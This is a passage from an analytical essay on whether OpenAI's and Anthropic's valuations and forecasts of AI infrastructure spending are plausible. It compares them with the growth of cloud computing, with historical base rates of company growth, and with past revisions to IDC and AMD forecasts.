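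OpenAI's revenue run rate has doubled since March while its valuation has risen by half, so it now needs slower growth than before to justify its valuation. Anthropic needs faster growth than before because its valuation has risen proportionally more than its revenue. The two companies now need almost the same growth rate, although Anthropic has recently been more successful at increasing revenue.

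These figures are slightly too high because they don't subtract cash. Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and it raised over $100 billion more from its listing and a related share sale to partners. Subtracting that money would lower the value of its operations, and the revenue it needs, by about a tenth. But Anthropic will probably spend most of the money on computing, and it would then have to earn that money back.

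### What the prices imply for 2030

Peterson's starting run rates date from spring 2026, so year four of his model falls in spring 2030. Revenue in the main case is then about $119 billion for OpenAI and $186 billion for Anthropic. In the favorable case it is $70 billion and $109 billion. With the December prices and run rates, revenue in the main case reaches about $180 billion and $295 billion in mid-2030.

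The $475 billion that the two companies would take in at December prices is 18% of the $2.6 trillion that BCG calculated the build-out requires customers to spend in 2030. Other sellers, such as Google and Microsoft, would have to bring in the rest. Shareholders could therefore be right about OpenAI and Anthropic even if customers spent far too little by 2030 to pay for the data centers.

However, the 2030 figures depend heavily on assuming constant growth, which puts most of the increase after 2030. Young companies usually grow fastest at first. Suppose that Anthropic's revenue grew 116% in the first year, 90% in the second and 70% in the third, slowing to 15% by the tenth. The December price would then require revenue of about $3.0 trillion in year ten instead of $3.3 trillion, but revenue in mid-2030 would be about $680 billion, more than twice as much as with constant growth. Both paths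 justify the same price, so the share price alone isn't enough to determine how much revenue investors expect in 2030.

### The companies' own projections

Both companies have told investors to expect much faster growth over the next few years than Peterson's main case requires.

OpenAI projected revenue of $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, according to a Financial Times report on a private presentation, relayed by 鲍 (2026) in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*. That is growth of 77% a year, and the 2030 figure is almost three times what the main case requires by then. OpenAI has since told investors it expects about $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. Revenue would then need to grow 49% a year to reach $350 billion in 2030.

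Anthropic expects revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion in 2028, according to a Reuters report that Peterson cites. In the main case, revenue doesn't reach that level until after the spring of 2030. If Anthropic met its forecast, it would need to grow about 29% a year for the following eight years to justify its May price, or about 40% a year after 2028 to justify the December price.

Anthropic's results make its forecast look achievable. It had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026. Oreskovic reports $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025. Anthropic grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026. To get from a run rate of $80 billion in October 2026 to $195 billion of revenue in 2028, it would have to grow about 70% a year.

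OpenAI's forecast is harder to reconcile with its latest figures. Revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Revenue also grew about 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026. But Forlini, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the run rate at the end of November was roughly unchanged from two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations.

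Revenue of $105 billion in 2027 is more than twice that run rate. To reach it with steady growth, OpenAI would have to raise its monthly revenue by about 10% every month from now until the end of 2027, when its run rate would be around $180 billion. If revenue stayed flat for three more months, it would have to grow faster after that.

Two months of flat revenue are weak evidence about growth over ten years. OpenAI's revenue has grown in bursts, including a rise of about 20% in July after a new model came out. The company says it is "rapidly growing" and that its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter. But the flat months came right after that quarter, and Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that people inside OpenAI attribute them to customers not increasing their spending.

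Data center capacity could also limit OpenAI's revenue. Peterson used Epoch AI's construction data to estimate the capacity OpenAI should have at the end of 2028, multiplied it by OpenAI's 2025 revenue per gigawatt, and got a run rate of roughly $100 billion. OpenAI expects to earn about that much a year earlier. To do so, it would need more sites than the eight Peterson counted, or more revenue per gigawatt, which is plausible as chips improve.

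### From losses to a 25% margin

Cash margins are a bigger problem for OpenAI than revenue. Peterson's main case starts from a margin of −10% and has OpenAI generating $14.6 billion of cash over the first five years. OpenAI projected a deficit of $278 billion for 2026 through 2030 on revenue of about $840 billion, an average margin of −33%. It expected to spend about $856 billion on computing alone, slightly more than its revenue.

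When Peterson replaced the first five years of cash flow with these losses, the revenue OpenAI would need in year ten to justify its March price of $852 billion rose from $1.32 trillion to $1.63 trillion. In the favorable case, it rose from $347 billion to $443 billion. If OpenAI reached its projected $350 billion in 2030, it would have to grow about 29% a year for another six years to reach $1.63 trillion, and turn its losses into a 25% margin.

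OpenAI now expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, up from the $25 billion it forecast in February, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026). It expects another $40 billion deficit in 2027. If it meets its revenue forecasts, its cash margin would improve from about −129% to −38%. OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, a person familiar with its finances told Fortune, so it can afford these deficits for some time. But it will need outside money well before the years that account for most of its valuation.

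Anthropic is much closer than OpenAI to breaking even. In the third quarter of 2026, it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of almost $17 billion, while OpenAI lost $13.5 billion on $10 billion. 杨 reports that Anthropic also had positive cash flow of $2.6 billion, about 15% of its revenue. If that figure is comparable with Peterson's measure, Anthropic is already ahead of the path in his main case. In 2025 it was far behind, with an operating loss of more than $8 billion, well above its revenue. Most of Anthropic's reported net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 comes from how the company accounts for its convertible notes, so it is a poor measure of how close the company is to breaking even.

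To keep a margin of 25% or more, Anthropic would have to spend a much smaller share of its revenue on research. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts its cost of revenue in the first half of 2026 at $2.4 billion, or 15% of sales. Computing for research and development cost another $9.7 billion, or 60%. Cloud marketplace fees were about 8% of revenue in 2025. If serving customers and paying marketplace fees together take 23% of revenue, a 25% margin leaves 52% for research, staff, taxes and everything else, and a 40% margin leaves 37%.

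Few companies keep 40% of their revenue as free cash flow. Peterson compares two mature businesses, the software company ServiceNow and the consulting firm Accenture. In 2025, their cash flow after buying property and equipment was 34.5% and 15.6% of revenue, respectively. Subtracting the value of the shares they gave to employees lowers the figures to 19.7% and 12.6%. Selling software that is already written costs very little, whereas AI companies pay for computing each time a customer uses a model. So the 25% in the main case is already a fairly high target, and 40% would probably require OpenAI and Anthropic to have little competition.

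### The case that the growth is attainable

Most businesses still spend very little on AI. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) reports that half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but that their payments made up less than 0.1% of their total expenses in the third quarter of 2026. At the December price, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about 11-fold in ten years in the favorable case and 42-fold in the main case. If these customers' spending grew in proportion, it would reach at most about 1% of their expenses in the favorable case and 4% in the main case. A company could plausibly spend 1% on AI that does part of its employees' work, but at 4%, Anthropic would probably be one of its largest suppliers.

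Fried also quotes the technology analyst Ben Bajarin, who notes that businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on enterprise software. At December prices, OpenAI and Anthropic together would need revenue of $1.4 trillion in the favorable case and $5.3 trillion in the main case. Even the lower figure nearly equals current software spending, so reaching it depends partly on savings on labor, as BCG's target does.

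Firms that already had ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025 were generating about four times as much text with it by March 2026, according to OpenAI figures that Peterson cites. Increased use by existing customers matters more than new subscriptions. Peterson calculates that 200 million consumer subscriptions and 100 million business seats would bring OpenAI only $52.8 billion a year, even though that is four times as many consumers and 11 times as many business users as it reported in February 2026. In the main case, OpenAI would need another $1.27 trillion from customers who pay by usage.

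New kinds of income could make up part of the difference. OpenAI's test of advertising in ChatGPT reached a run rate of more than $100 million in under six weeks, and it also sells cybersecurity products. Its chief financial officer has proposed charging for results or taking a share of the income from discoveries made with its models. Peterson considers this one possible explanation for the high valuations, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published what it expects to earn this way. OpenAI's GPT-5 helped the biotechnology company Ginkgo cut the cost of producing one protein by 40%. Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work, but neither company has disclosed whether OpenAI gets a share of the sales.

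Installing AI for customers is another option, and OpenAI has set up a company to do it, but services alone can't justify the valuations. Accenture, with about $70 billion of revenue, generated $10.9 billion of cash in fiscal 2025. That is about 3% of the yearly cash that either OpenAI or Anthropic needs by year ten in the main case, even at the spring prices.

Better AI could also speed up revenue growth directly. If models help develop successors that are much more capable and cost less, customers may pay for work that no model can do today. This could increase both revenue and margins, but only if the companies kept some of the gains instead of passing them all on through lower prices.

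### Price cuts, rivals and slowing growth

鲍 reports that competition has already forced OpenAI to cut prices sharply to win business customers. Anthropic warns in its stock-market filing that it may also have to lower its token prices. Customers who use more don't necessarily pay much more. In data from Vercel, a company that routes requests to many AI models, OpenAI's token volume nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but its value at list prices rose only about 15%. Vercel handles a small part of the market, and an unusual one because its customers can easily switch models, so its data is better evidence of what competition can do than of OpenAI's overall revenue.

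OpenAI's revenue was recently flat for two months, which The Wall Street Journal attributed partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Google's latest model has meanwhile been gaining market share, and Amazon has released its own open model. Rivals can interrupt growth this quickly, so it is hard to be confident about margins after 2036, which account for about three-quarters of the value in Peterson's main case.

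Customers can also reduce their spending faster than the AI companies can reduce theirs. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's customers may cut their use or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic must pay for much of its computing regardless of use. If demand fell short, Anthropic's margin would shrink along with its revenue.

Anthropic expects its growth rate "to decline over time". A slowdown is to be expected after a 1,300% rise in half-year revenue, and growth could slow a great deal without falling below 45% a year, so how fast it slows matters more than whether it slows. If Anthropic's quarterly growth of 47% halved every quarter from now on, its run rate would level off at about $105 billion, roughly half of what it expects to earn in 2028.

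The size of the whole market also limits how much revenue the two companies can earn. Peterson assumes, for illustration, that customers worldwide spend $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036. Gartner's figure for 2026 is $1.04 trillion, so spending would have to grow about 17% a year. At the spring prices, OpenAI and Anthropic together would need 56% of the $5 trillion in the main case and 15% in the favorable one. At $1.43 trillion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Anthropic, which is close to their December prices, they would need 107% and 28%. With a 15% discount rate and a 25% margin, this second pair of prices can be right only if the market grows to more than $5 trillion or the companies earn a lot from other sources, such as advertising.

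## How the implied growth compares with the history of cloud computing

Eight of the forecasts covered so far imply growth of 16% to 48% a year:

| Forecast | What it counts | Start | End | Years | Growth per year | Growth if measured 2025–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Chips, buildings and power | $765 billion (2026) | $1.6 trillion (2031) | 5 | 16% | 29% |
| Gartner | AI providers' infrastructure | $1 trillion (2026) | $1.9 trillion (2030) | 4 | 17% | 29% |
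| McKinsey | AI data centers | $545 billion (2025) | $1.3 trillion (2030) | 5 | 19% | 19% |
| 451 Research | Hardware, software and rented accelerators | $337 billion (2025) | $1.16 trillion (2030) | 5 | 28% | 28% |
| IDC | Servers and storage | $318 billion (2025) | $1 trillion (2029) | 4 | 33% | 31% |
| Citi | AI capital expenditure | $1 trillion (2026) | $3.8 trillion (2030) | 4 | 40% | 48% |
| BCG | Chips, computing rental and tokens | $360 billion (2025) | $2.3 trillion (2030) | 5 | 45% | 45% |
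| Nvidia | "AI infrastructure", undefined | $500–600 billion (2025) | $3.5 trillion (2030) | 5 | 42–48% | 42–48% |

The last column compares all eight forecasts over the same five years. The figures for the three forecasts that start in 2026 rest on the assumption that spending rises 85% that year, as the capital expenditure of hyperscalers and neoclouds is on course to do. The figure for Goldman is based on a 2030 value of $1.5 trillion.

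Goldman's 16% and Gartner's 17% are the lowest growth rates, but they start after a year in which spending nearly doubled. Measured from 2025, both forecasts imply 29%, almost the same as those from 451 Research and IDC. McKinsey's 19% is lower, probably because it dates from April 2025, before most of the recent increase. If McKinsey is excluded, using a common base year narrows the gap between the lowest and highest rates from 32 percentage points to about 20.

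What a forecast counts greatly affects its dollar amounts but usually has little effect on its growth rate. BCG's forecast may be an exception because it counts rentals and tokens as well as chips. In 451 Research's model, rented accelerators grow 48% a year and hardware 26%, so a market that includes more services will tend to grow faster.

Citi's figure for 2030 is two to two and a half times as large as Goldman's and Gartner's, even though all three count investment in AI infrastructure and start from $765 billion to $1 trillion in 2026. The gap comes from different expectations of growth after 2026 rather than from scope. Disagreements of this kind account for most of the remaining 20 points.

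Cloud computing is the closest precedent for judging these rates. Many of the same companies built it, using similar data centers, and it has about two decades of sales history.

### Cloud's record since 2015

The market research firm Synergy Research Group adds up what businesses pay for rented computing, platforms for building software, and provider-hosted private clouds. Its *AWS Remains Dominant Despite Microsoft and Google Growth Surges* (2016) puts the total for 2015 at just over $23 billion. By the firm's count, the total rose to $129 billion in 2020 (*Cloud Market Ends 2020 on a High*) and $419 billion in 2025 (*GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*, 2026). The firm described the private part of the market slightly differently in 2016, so the 2015 figure may not be exactly comparable with the later ones.

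Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has been the largest provider throughout. Its sales were almost $8 billion in 2015 (Nextgov, *Amazon Web Services Is Now an $8 Billion-a-Year Cloud-Computing Machine*, 2016), about $45 billion in 2020 (Amazon's yearly results) and about $129 billion in 2025 (Amazon, 2026).

| | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 | Growth per year, 2015–2020 | Growth per year, 2020–2025 |
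|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud market | $23 billion | $129 billion | $419 billion | 41% | 27% |
| AWS | $8 billion | $45 billion | $129 billion | 42% | 23% |

These averages hide a slowdown followed by a recovery. The yearly figures below use two more releases, Synergy Research Group's *As Quarterly Cloud Spending Jumps to Over $50B, Microsoft Looms Larger* (2022) and Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Jumped to $330 billion in 2024* (2025), and the 2019 total of $96 billion from CRN's *Cloud Surge*:

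| Year | Cloud market | Growth | Dollars added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $129 billion | 34% | $33 billion |
| 2021 | $178 billion | 37% | $49 billion |
| 2022 | $228 billion | 28% | $50 billion |
| 2023 | $270 billion | 18% | $42 billion |
| 2024 | $330 billion | 22% | $60 billion |
| 2025 | $419 billion | 27% | $89 billion |
| 12 months to September 2026 | $559 billion | 43% | $169 billion |

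The last row adds up four quarters, including the $129 billion in CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q1 2026* and the $143 billion in CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. In the third quarter of 2026, the market reached $168 billion, 55% more than a year earlier, as Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports. It had doubled in eight quarters. The three largest providers grew at very different rates:

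| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | $46.0 billion | 39% |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% |

AWS's figure is the most reliable of the three measures of cloud sales. The Azure figure may be an estimate because Microsoft doesn't separate its cloud revenue the way its rivals do, as Fierce Network's *GenAI generating monster cloud growth* points out. Google's figure includes some sales outside the market Synergy measures. Synergy gives Google a 16% share of that market, which would be about $27 billion.

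AWS sales rose 39%, their fastest growth in nearly five years. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026).

### How much of the recent growth is AI

Using the cloud's 55% growth in 2026 to support a forecast of 45% growth in AI infrastructure spending is partly circular. AI companies are among the cloud's biggest new customers, and they pay for much of their computing with money from investors who expect AI to grow quickly.

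Before AI demand arrived, the cloud market was slowing. It grew 18% in the third quarter of 2023, according to Synergy Research Group's *AI Helps to Stabilize Quarterly Cloud Market Growth Rate* (2023). Synergy later estimated that generative AI had caused at least half of the increase in cloud revenue since ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. The market added $102 billion between 2022 and 2024, so everything else contributed at most $51 billion, or growth of about 11% a year. At that pace, the market would have reached about $310 billion in 2025 instead of $419 billion.

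The 11% is probably too low an estimate of how fast the cloud would have grown without AI, because some customers must have paid for AI with money they would otherwise have spent on ordinary cloud services.

AI's contribution has grown since then. Cloud services specific to generative AI grew 140% to 180% in the second quarter of 2025, according to TechInsights' *Q2 Cloud Market Nears $100 Billion Milestone*. Some AI developers now sell enough computing and model access that Synergy ranks them as cloud providers. Haranas gives SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, 3% of the market and Anthropic 2%, or about $8 billion together in the third quarter of 2026. These two account for only a little of the market's 55% growth, since the rest of the market would have grown 47% even if neither had sold any cloud services a year earlier. Most of the AI demand is in the established providers' sales,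 where outsiders can't easily separate it from other demand.

The years from 2015 to 2022 are the best independent comparison. The cloud market grew by an average of 39% a year over that period, with annual growth falling from 52% in 2015 to 28% in 2022. The year 2023 is also useful, since AI had only begun to affect sales.

### The same age

Amazon launched its first major cloud services in 2006. If the AI boom began with ChatGPT, 2025 was about its third year, which corresponds to 2009 for the cloud. Cloud revenue grew an average of 52% a year over the decade to 2020, according to Synergy Research Group's *2020* (2021). If that is a compound rate, the market was worth about $2 billion in 2010 and grew about 64% a year until 2015.

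Every forecast in the first table assumes slower growth than that. But the comparison makes the AI forecasts look much easier to meet than they are, because the AI infrastructure market in 2025 was more than 150 times as large as the cloud market in 2010. A new product can grow 64% a year from $2 billion by winning a few hundred large customers.

The result also depends on which year is treated as the start of AI. One could just as well choose 2012, when a neural network trained on Nvidia GPUs won a prominent image-recognition contest and researchers began buying the chips for AI. AI in 2025 would then be the same age as cloud computing in 2019. Over the next five years, cloud revenue grew 28% a year, the same rate that 451 Research forecasts for AI infrastructure. Depending on the starting date, the same-age comparison gives growth rates from 28% to 64%, so it can support very different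 forecasts.

### The same size

The most demanding test of a growth rate is a comparison with growth at the same market size, because a smaller market needs fewer new sales to grow by the same percentage. To grow 45% in a year, a $23 billion market, the size of the cloud market in 2015, would have to add about $10 billion in sales, while a $337 billion market would have to add $152 billion. Customers have to find that money in budgets that grow slowly, and suppliers have to build factories, power plants and data centers to meet the demand.

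The cloud market reached $330 billion in 2024, close to IDC's and 451 Research's figures for AI infrastructure in 2025. It then grew 27% in 2025, and if the fourth quarter of 2026 only matches the third, it will grow about 45% in 2026, to just over $600 billion. This record appears to support all but the highest forecasts, but it covers only two years, and AI drove much of the growth in both.

The most comparable growth rates with little AI demand come from years when the cloud market was slightly smaller. It grew 28% in 2022, from $178 billion to $228 billion, and 18% in 2023. The 18% may understate how fast a market of that size can grow, since Synergy Research Group attributed part of the weakness to economic and political conditions at the time. A reasonable benchmark is therefore 18% to 28% a year, probably closer to the lower end for a market of more than $300 billion.

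If AI infrastructure revenue grew 18% a year from 451 Research's figure of $337 billion in 2025, it would reach about $770 billion in 2030, one-third less than the company forecasts. 451 Research expects growth to average 28% a year over those five years, from a base nearly twice as large as the cloud's. The cloud grew 28% in 2022 but slowed to 18% the next year. Rates of 40% to 48% are roughly double what the cloud achieved at a similar size without a boost from AI.

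### Dollars added per year

Percentages can make similar forecasts look different. The average amount that each forecast adds per year is easier to compare:

| | Average added per year |
|---|---|
| Cloud market, 2015–2020 | $21 billion |
| Cloud market, 2020–2025 | $58 billion |
| Cloud market, 12 months to September 2026 | $169 billion |
| McKinsey | $151 billion |
| 451 Research | $165 billion |
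| Goldman Sachs | $167 billion |
| IDC | $171 billion |
| Gartner | $225 billion |
| BCG | $388 billion |
| Nvidia | $580–600 billion |
| Citi | $700 billion |

In four of the forecasts, the market grows by $151 billion to $171 billion a year, although their published growth rates range from 16% to 33%. These annual increases are nearly three times the average for cloud computing between 2020 and 2025, and about the same as its increase in the latest twelve months. Nvidia and Citi expect annual increases of ten to twelve times the 2020–2025 average.

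If this comparison uses only the years before the boom, it is even less favorable to AI than the comparison at the same size. But a bigger market normally adds more dollars, and both prices and the world economy have grown since 2015. The dollar amounts are more useful for measuring how much suppliers and customers would have to change. Citi's $3.8 trillion would be about 3.5% of today's world output of roughly $110 trillion, while the entire cloud market of 2025 was 0.4%.

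### Existing budgets and wages

Companies that rented cloud servers could pay for them with the money they saved by not replacing their own, an advantage that AI may lack. Synergy Research Group found that in the decade when cloud revenue grew 52% a year, companies' spending on equipment and software for their own data centers grew only 2% a year. The two markets were almost equal in 2019. In 2020, cloud revenue grew 35%, to almost $130 billion, while spending on company-owned data centers fell 6%, to $89 billion.

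In 2010, companies spent about $73 billion on their own data centers and about $2 billion on the cloud. The combined total grew by an estimated 11% a year, to about $218 billion in 2020. Cloud spending grew almost five times as fast as the total because nearly all the new money went to the cloud.

AI can take over some existing technology budgets too, but its defenders expect much of the money to come from wages, a far larger pool. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* gives a rough idea of the amounts. If tasks people can do remotely account for 20% of world output, or $22 trillion, and AI makes people 10% more productive at them, the gain is $2.2 trillion a year. A seller that captured 10% of that gain would earn $220 billion, more than the cloud market's total revenue in 2021.

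Epoch AI calls these inputs speculative, and some published estimates of AI's effect on productivity are negative. Even with them, $220 billion is far below the $2.6 trillion that BCG says customers would have to spend in 2030. Reaching that amount would take a larger gain in productivity, a larger share for the sellers, or uses beyond remote work. A company also has to reorganize jobs before it can save on wages, and reorganizing usually takes longer than canceling an order for servers.

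The strongest evidence on the other side is how quickly people have started using AI. *Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, compared with seven years for the internet and 16 for mobile phones. Only 16% of people worldwide had used generative AI by the second half of 2025, so the number of users can still grow substantially. But many AI users pay nothing, while cloud customers were mostly businesses that paid from the start. AWS's operating profit was almost a quarter of its sales in 2015.

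### Selling services and buying hardware

Cloud revenue comes from services, while most AI infrastructure forecasts count equipment purchases, which rise and fall much more sharply. Suppose a provider owns 100 servers and needs 40% more capacity next year, so it buys 40. If it needs only 20% more than its 140 servers the year after, it buys 28. Its rental business is still growing 20%, but its purchases have fallen 30%. Replacing old servers would make the fall smaller but wouldn't remove it.

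The same effect makes purchases grow faster than services when demand speeds up. In 2025, hyperscalers and neoclouds raised their capital expenditure by 71% while cloud revenue grew 27%. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon still expects to spend $220 billion this year, up from $128 billion in 2025. The $220 billion includes robots and satellites, but the 72% increase is still well above AWS's 39% growth. Over the twelve months to September, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more cash than it brought in, although AWS was highly profitable.

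One part of 451 Research's forecast can be compared directly with cloud computing, because both count revenue from services. The company expects revenue from rented accelerators to rise from $20 billion in 2025 to $145 billion in 2030, or 48% a year. Cloud revenue started at nearly the same size and grew only a little more slowly, from $23 billion in 2015 to $129 billion in 2020, so the forecast for this part of the market has a good precedent. However, rented accelerators make up only 12% of 451 Research's 2030 total, and the rest is mostly hardware.

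The revenue of the businesses that buy hardware is a more useful test of hardware forecasts. Synergy expects yearly revenue from cloud services, online software, social media and search to more than triple between 2025 and 2031 and pass $5 trillion, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Synergy*, a Ukrainian news report. That is a little over 20% growth a year and implies about $4.2 trillion in 2030. These businesses took in $497 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $2 trillion a year.

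Goldman's $765 billion of investment in 2026 equals 38% of that yearly revenue, and its roughly $1.5 trillion in 2030 would equal 36%, so investment and revenue grow at nearly the same pace in Goldman's model. In Citi's forecast, investment rises from 50% of revenue to about 90%. The hyperscalers wouldn't have to cover all of it, because governments, AI companies and others pay for part. Even so, Citi's and Synergy's forecasts are hard to reconcile without much more outside money or a large new source of revenue.

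### How often large companies have grown this fast

Forecasters start with a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases, then adjust it for what is special about the case at hand. Mauboussin and Callahan, of the investment manager Counterpoint Global, calculated how fast US public companies' sales grew over five-year periods between 1950 and 2024. Companies that began with sales of $8 billion to $12 billion, in 2024 dollars, grew an average of 5.7% a year, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points. Growth of 40% to 50% a year is 3.6 to 4.6 standard deviations above that average.

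Under a normal distribution, growth of 45% would happen about once in 46,000 cases. Extreme results are more common among actual companies. About one in 1,000 grew 55% to 60% a year, when a normal distribution would predict almost none. Growth of 40% to 50% is therefore more common than the standard deviations suggest, but it's still very rare. Companies also rarely grew 20% a year for ten years, even from a low starting revenue, according to Mauboussin's earlier research as summarized in *A World of Accelerating Growth* (Chong, 2022).

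In 2025, OpenAI projected revenue of $200 billion in 2030, which required growth of 73% a year. In a record of more than 16,400 five-year periods, no company with starting sales of at least $6.5 billion had grown that fast. OpenAI later raised its projection to $350 billion, which requires growth of 93% a year from its 2025 revenue.

An outcome that has never happened in N independent trials could still have a probability as high as about 3/N, by a common rule of thumb. For 16,400 periods, that limit is 0.02%. But the periods aren't independent, because they overlap and the same companies appear many times. In another of Mauboussin and Callahan's samples, almost 18,900 periods came from only 2,229 companies. Using that number of companies as N gives a limit of 0.13%, which is probably a better guide.

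New evidence can raise a low starting estimate a great deal and still leave failure far more likely than success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company in 1,000 sustains such growth, and that a year like OpenAI's 2025, when revenue rose about 250%, is 50 times as common among those companies as among the rest. After a year like that, a company's chance of sustaining the growth rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 21.

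Epoch AI looked for the closest precedents and found seven US companies that grew from about $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue in ten years or less without relying mainly on acquisitions. Tesla and Meta took seven years; Nvidia, Apple and Amazon took eight; Walmart took nine; and Google took ten. Their median growth was about 30% a year. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, took five years, growing about 58% a year. The search relied partly on answers from AI models, so it may have missed some companies.

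Very fast growth at this size has sometimes come from a temporary boom. Gilead Sciences more than doubled its revenue in 2014, to $25 billion, with a new hepatitis C drug. The gas exporter Cheniere Energy doubled its revenue in 2022, when gas prices spiked. Both companies' sales declined within two years.

Nvidia is the main evidence that AI has changed what growth is possible. Its revenue was about $27 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2022. If it meets its guidance for the current quarter, its revenue will be about $424 billion in the year ending in January 2027. That is growth of 74% a year for five years, faster than any company of at least $6.5 billion in Mauboussin and Callahan's data, which end in 2024. But Nvidia's growth has the same weakness as evidence for the AI forecasts as the cloud's growth in 2026, because it comes from the build-out being forecast.

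Base rates for company growth are an imperfect guide to the growth of whole markets. A company can outgrow its market by taking customers from rivals, which a market can't do. But analysts draw the boundaries of a new market around whatever is growing, so fast-growing markets are easier to find than fast-growing companies. The base rates apply most directly to the largest suppliers, which have to grow about as fast as the market to keep their share.

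Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, believes AWS will have more than $1 trillion in yearly sales in the next five to ten years, D'Innocenzio reports. To reach $1 trillion in five years from its current run rate of $184 billion, AWS would have to grow 40% a year. It grew about that fast from 2015 to 2020, starting from $8 billion. Reaching $1 trillion in ten years would take growth of 18% a year, the rate at which the cloud market grew in 2023, its slowest year of this decade.

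## How earlier forecasts of AI spending have fared

Forecasters update their forecasts every few months, and most updates since 2023 have raised the previous figures. Some increases correct estimates that were too low, but others come from including more categories or using a later end date.

### IDC's forecasts since 2024

IDC has counted servers and storage for AI throughout, so its editions are fairly easy to compare:

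| Edition | Latest result | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | $31.8 billion, first half of 2024 | More than $100 billion in 2028 |
| February 2025 | $47.4 billion, first half of 2024 | $223 billion in 2028 |
| October 2025 | $82.0 billion, second quarter of 2025 | $758 billion in 2029 |
| February 2026 | $86 billion, third quarter of 2025 | $902 billion in 2029 |
| April 2026 | $89.9 billion, fourth quarter of 2025 | More than $1 trillion in 2029 |
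| July 2026 | $89.7 billion, first quarter of 2026 | $1.08 trillion in 2029 |

About half of the first increase in the forecast for 2028 came from a revised estimate of past spending. IDC's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Spending to Surpass the $100B USD Mark* and *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Spending to Surpass the $200Bn USD Mark* (2025) cover the same half-year, but the later edition's spending figure for that period is 49% higher.

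The February 2025 forecast was still far too low. Spending in 2025 was $318 billion, 43% more than IDC had expected for 2028. Extending that forecast by a year, at the 34% growth IDC then expected for the United States, gives about $300 billion in 2029. The latest forecast for 2029 is 3.6 times as high.

IDC's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Spending to Reach $758Bn USD Mark by 2029* (2025) attributes the largest increase to the growing pipelines of major vendors and buyers, which led IDC to stop expecting a slowdown in late 2025 and early 2026. Quarterly spending rose only 9% between the second quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, while the forecast for 2029 rose 42%. Fernandez (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Spending Reached a Record $86B in Q3 2025*, projected $334 billion for 2025. The actual total was $16 billion lower, yet IDC raised its forecast for 2029 again. These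 later increases must therefore depend more on what companies planned to buy than on what they had already bought.

IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026) forecasts spending of $497 billion for 2026. To reach that total, spending would have to average $136 billion a quarter for the rest of the year, 51% more than in the first quarter. Nvidia's data center revenue of $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October suggests that spending picked up.

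Forecasts made before the boom was well established missed by even more. In December 2023, the technology news site The Next Platform reported that IDC expected the entire server market, including non-AI servers, to be worth just under $200 billion in 2027. Vendors sold $166.3 billion of servers in the second quarter of 2026 alone (Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez, 2026, *Worldwide Server Market Revenue Hits Record $166.3 Billion in the Second Quarter*). Higher prices account for part of the difference.

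### AMD's market estimates

The chip designer AMD, which competes with Nvidia, has published estimates of its potential market since 2022:

| Date | What AMD counted | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | AI accelerators | $30 billion (2023) | $150 billion (2027) | 50% |
| December 2023 | AI accelerators | $45 billion (2023) | $400 billion (2027) | 73% |
| June 2025 | AI accelerators | Not given | $500 billion (2028) | 60% |
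| November 2025 | All data center chips | Not given | $1 trillion (2030) | Not given |
| July 2026 | AI accelerators | $200 billion (2025) | $1.4 trillion (2030) | 48% |

The Next Platform called AMD's $400 billion estimate of the 2027 AI market crazy. It calculated that IDC's server forecast allowed for only about $50 billion of GPUs that year. But even AMD's estimate implied too little growth by 2025. Wccftech's *AMD Nearly Triples 2027 AI Market Estimate* gives the starting value as $45 billion in 2023, so growth at a constant annual rate would have brought the market to about $134 billion in 2025. AMD (2026) now puts the 2025 market at about $200 billion.

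AMD's forecast rose from $400 billion to $1.4 trillion mostly because its end year moved from 2027 to 2030. With steady growth, the newest forecast implies about $436 billion in 2027, only 9% more than AMD forecast in December 2023. It implies about $640 billion in 2028. Zuhair's *AMD’s CEO Lisa Su Believes AI Data Center Accelerator Market Will Scale* reports a forecast of $500 billion for that year. If AMD expects faster growth in the early years, it has raised its forecasts for 2027 and 2028 by more than these figures suggest.

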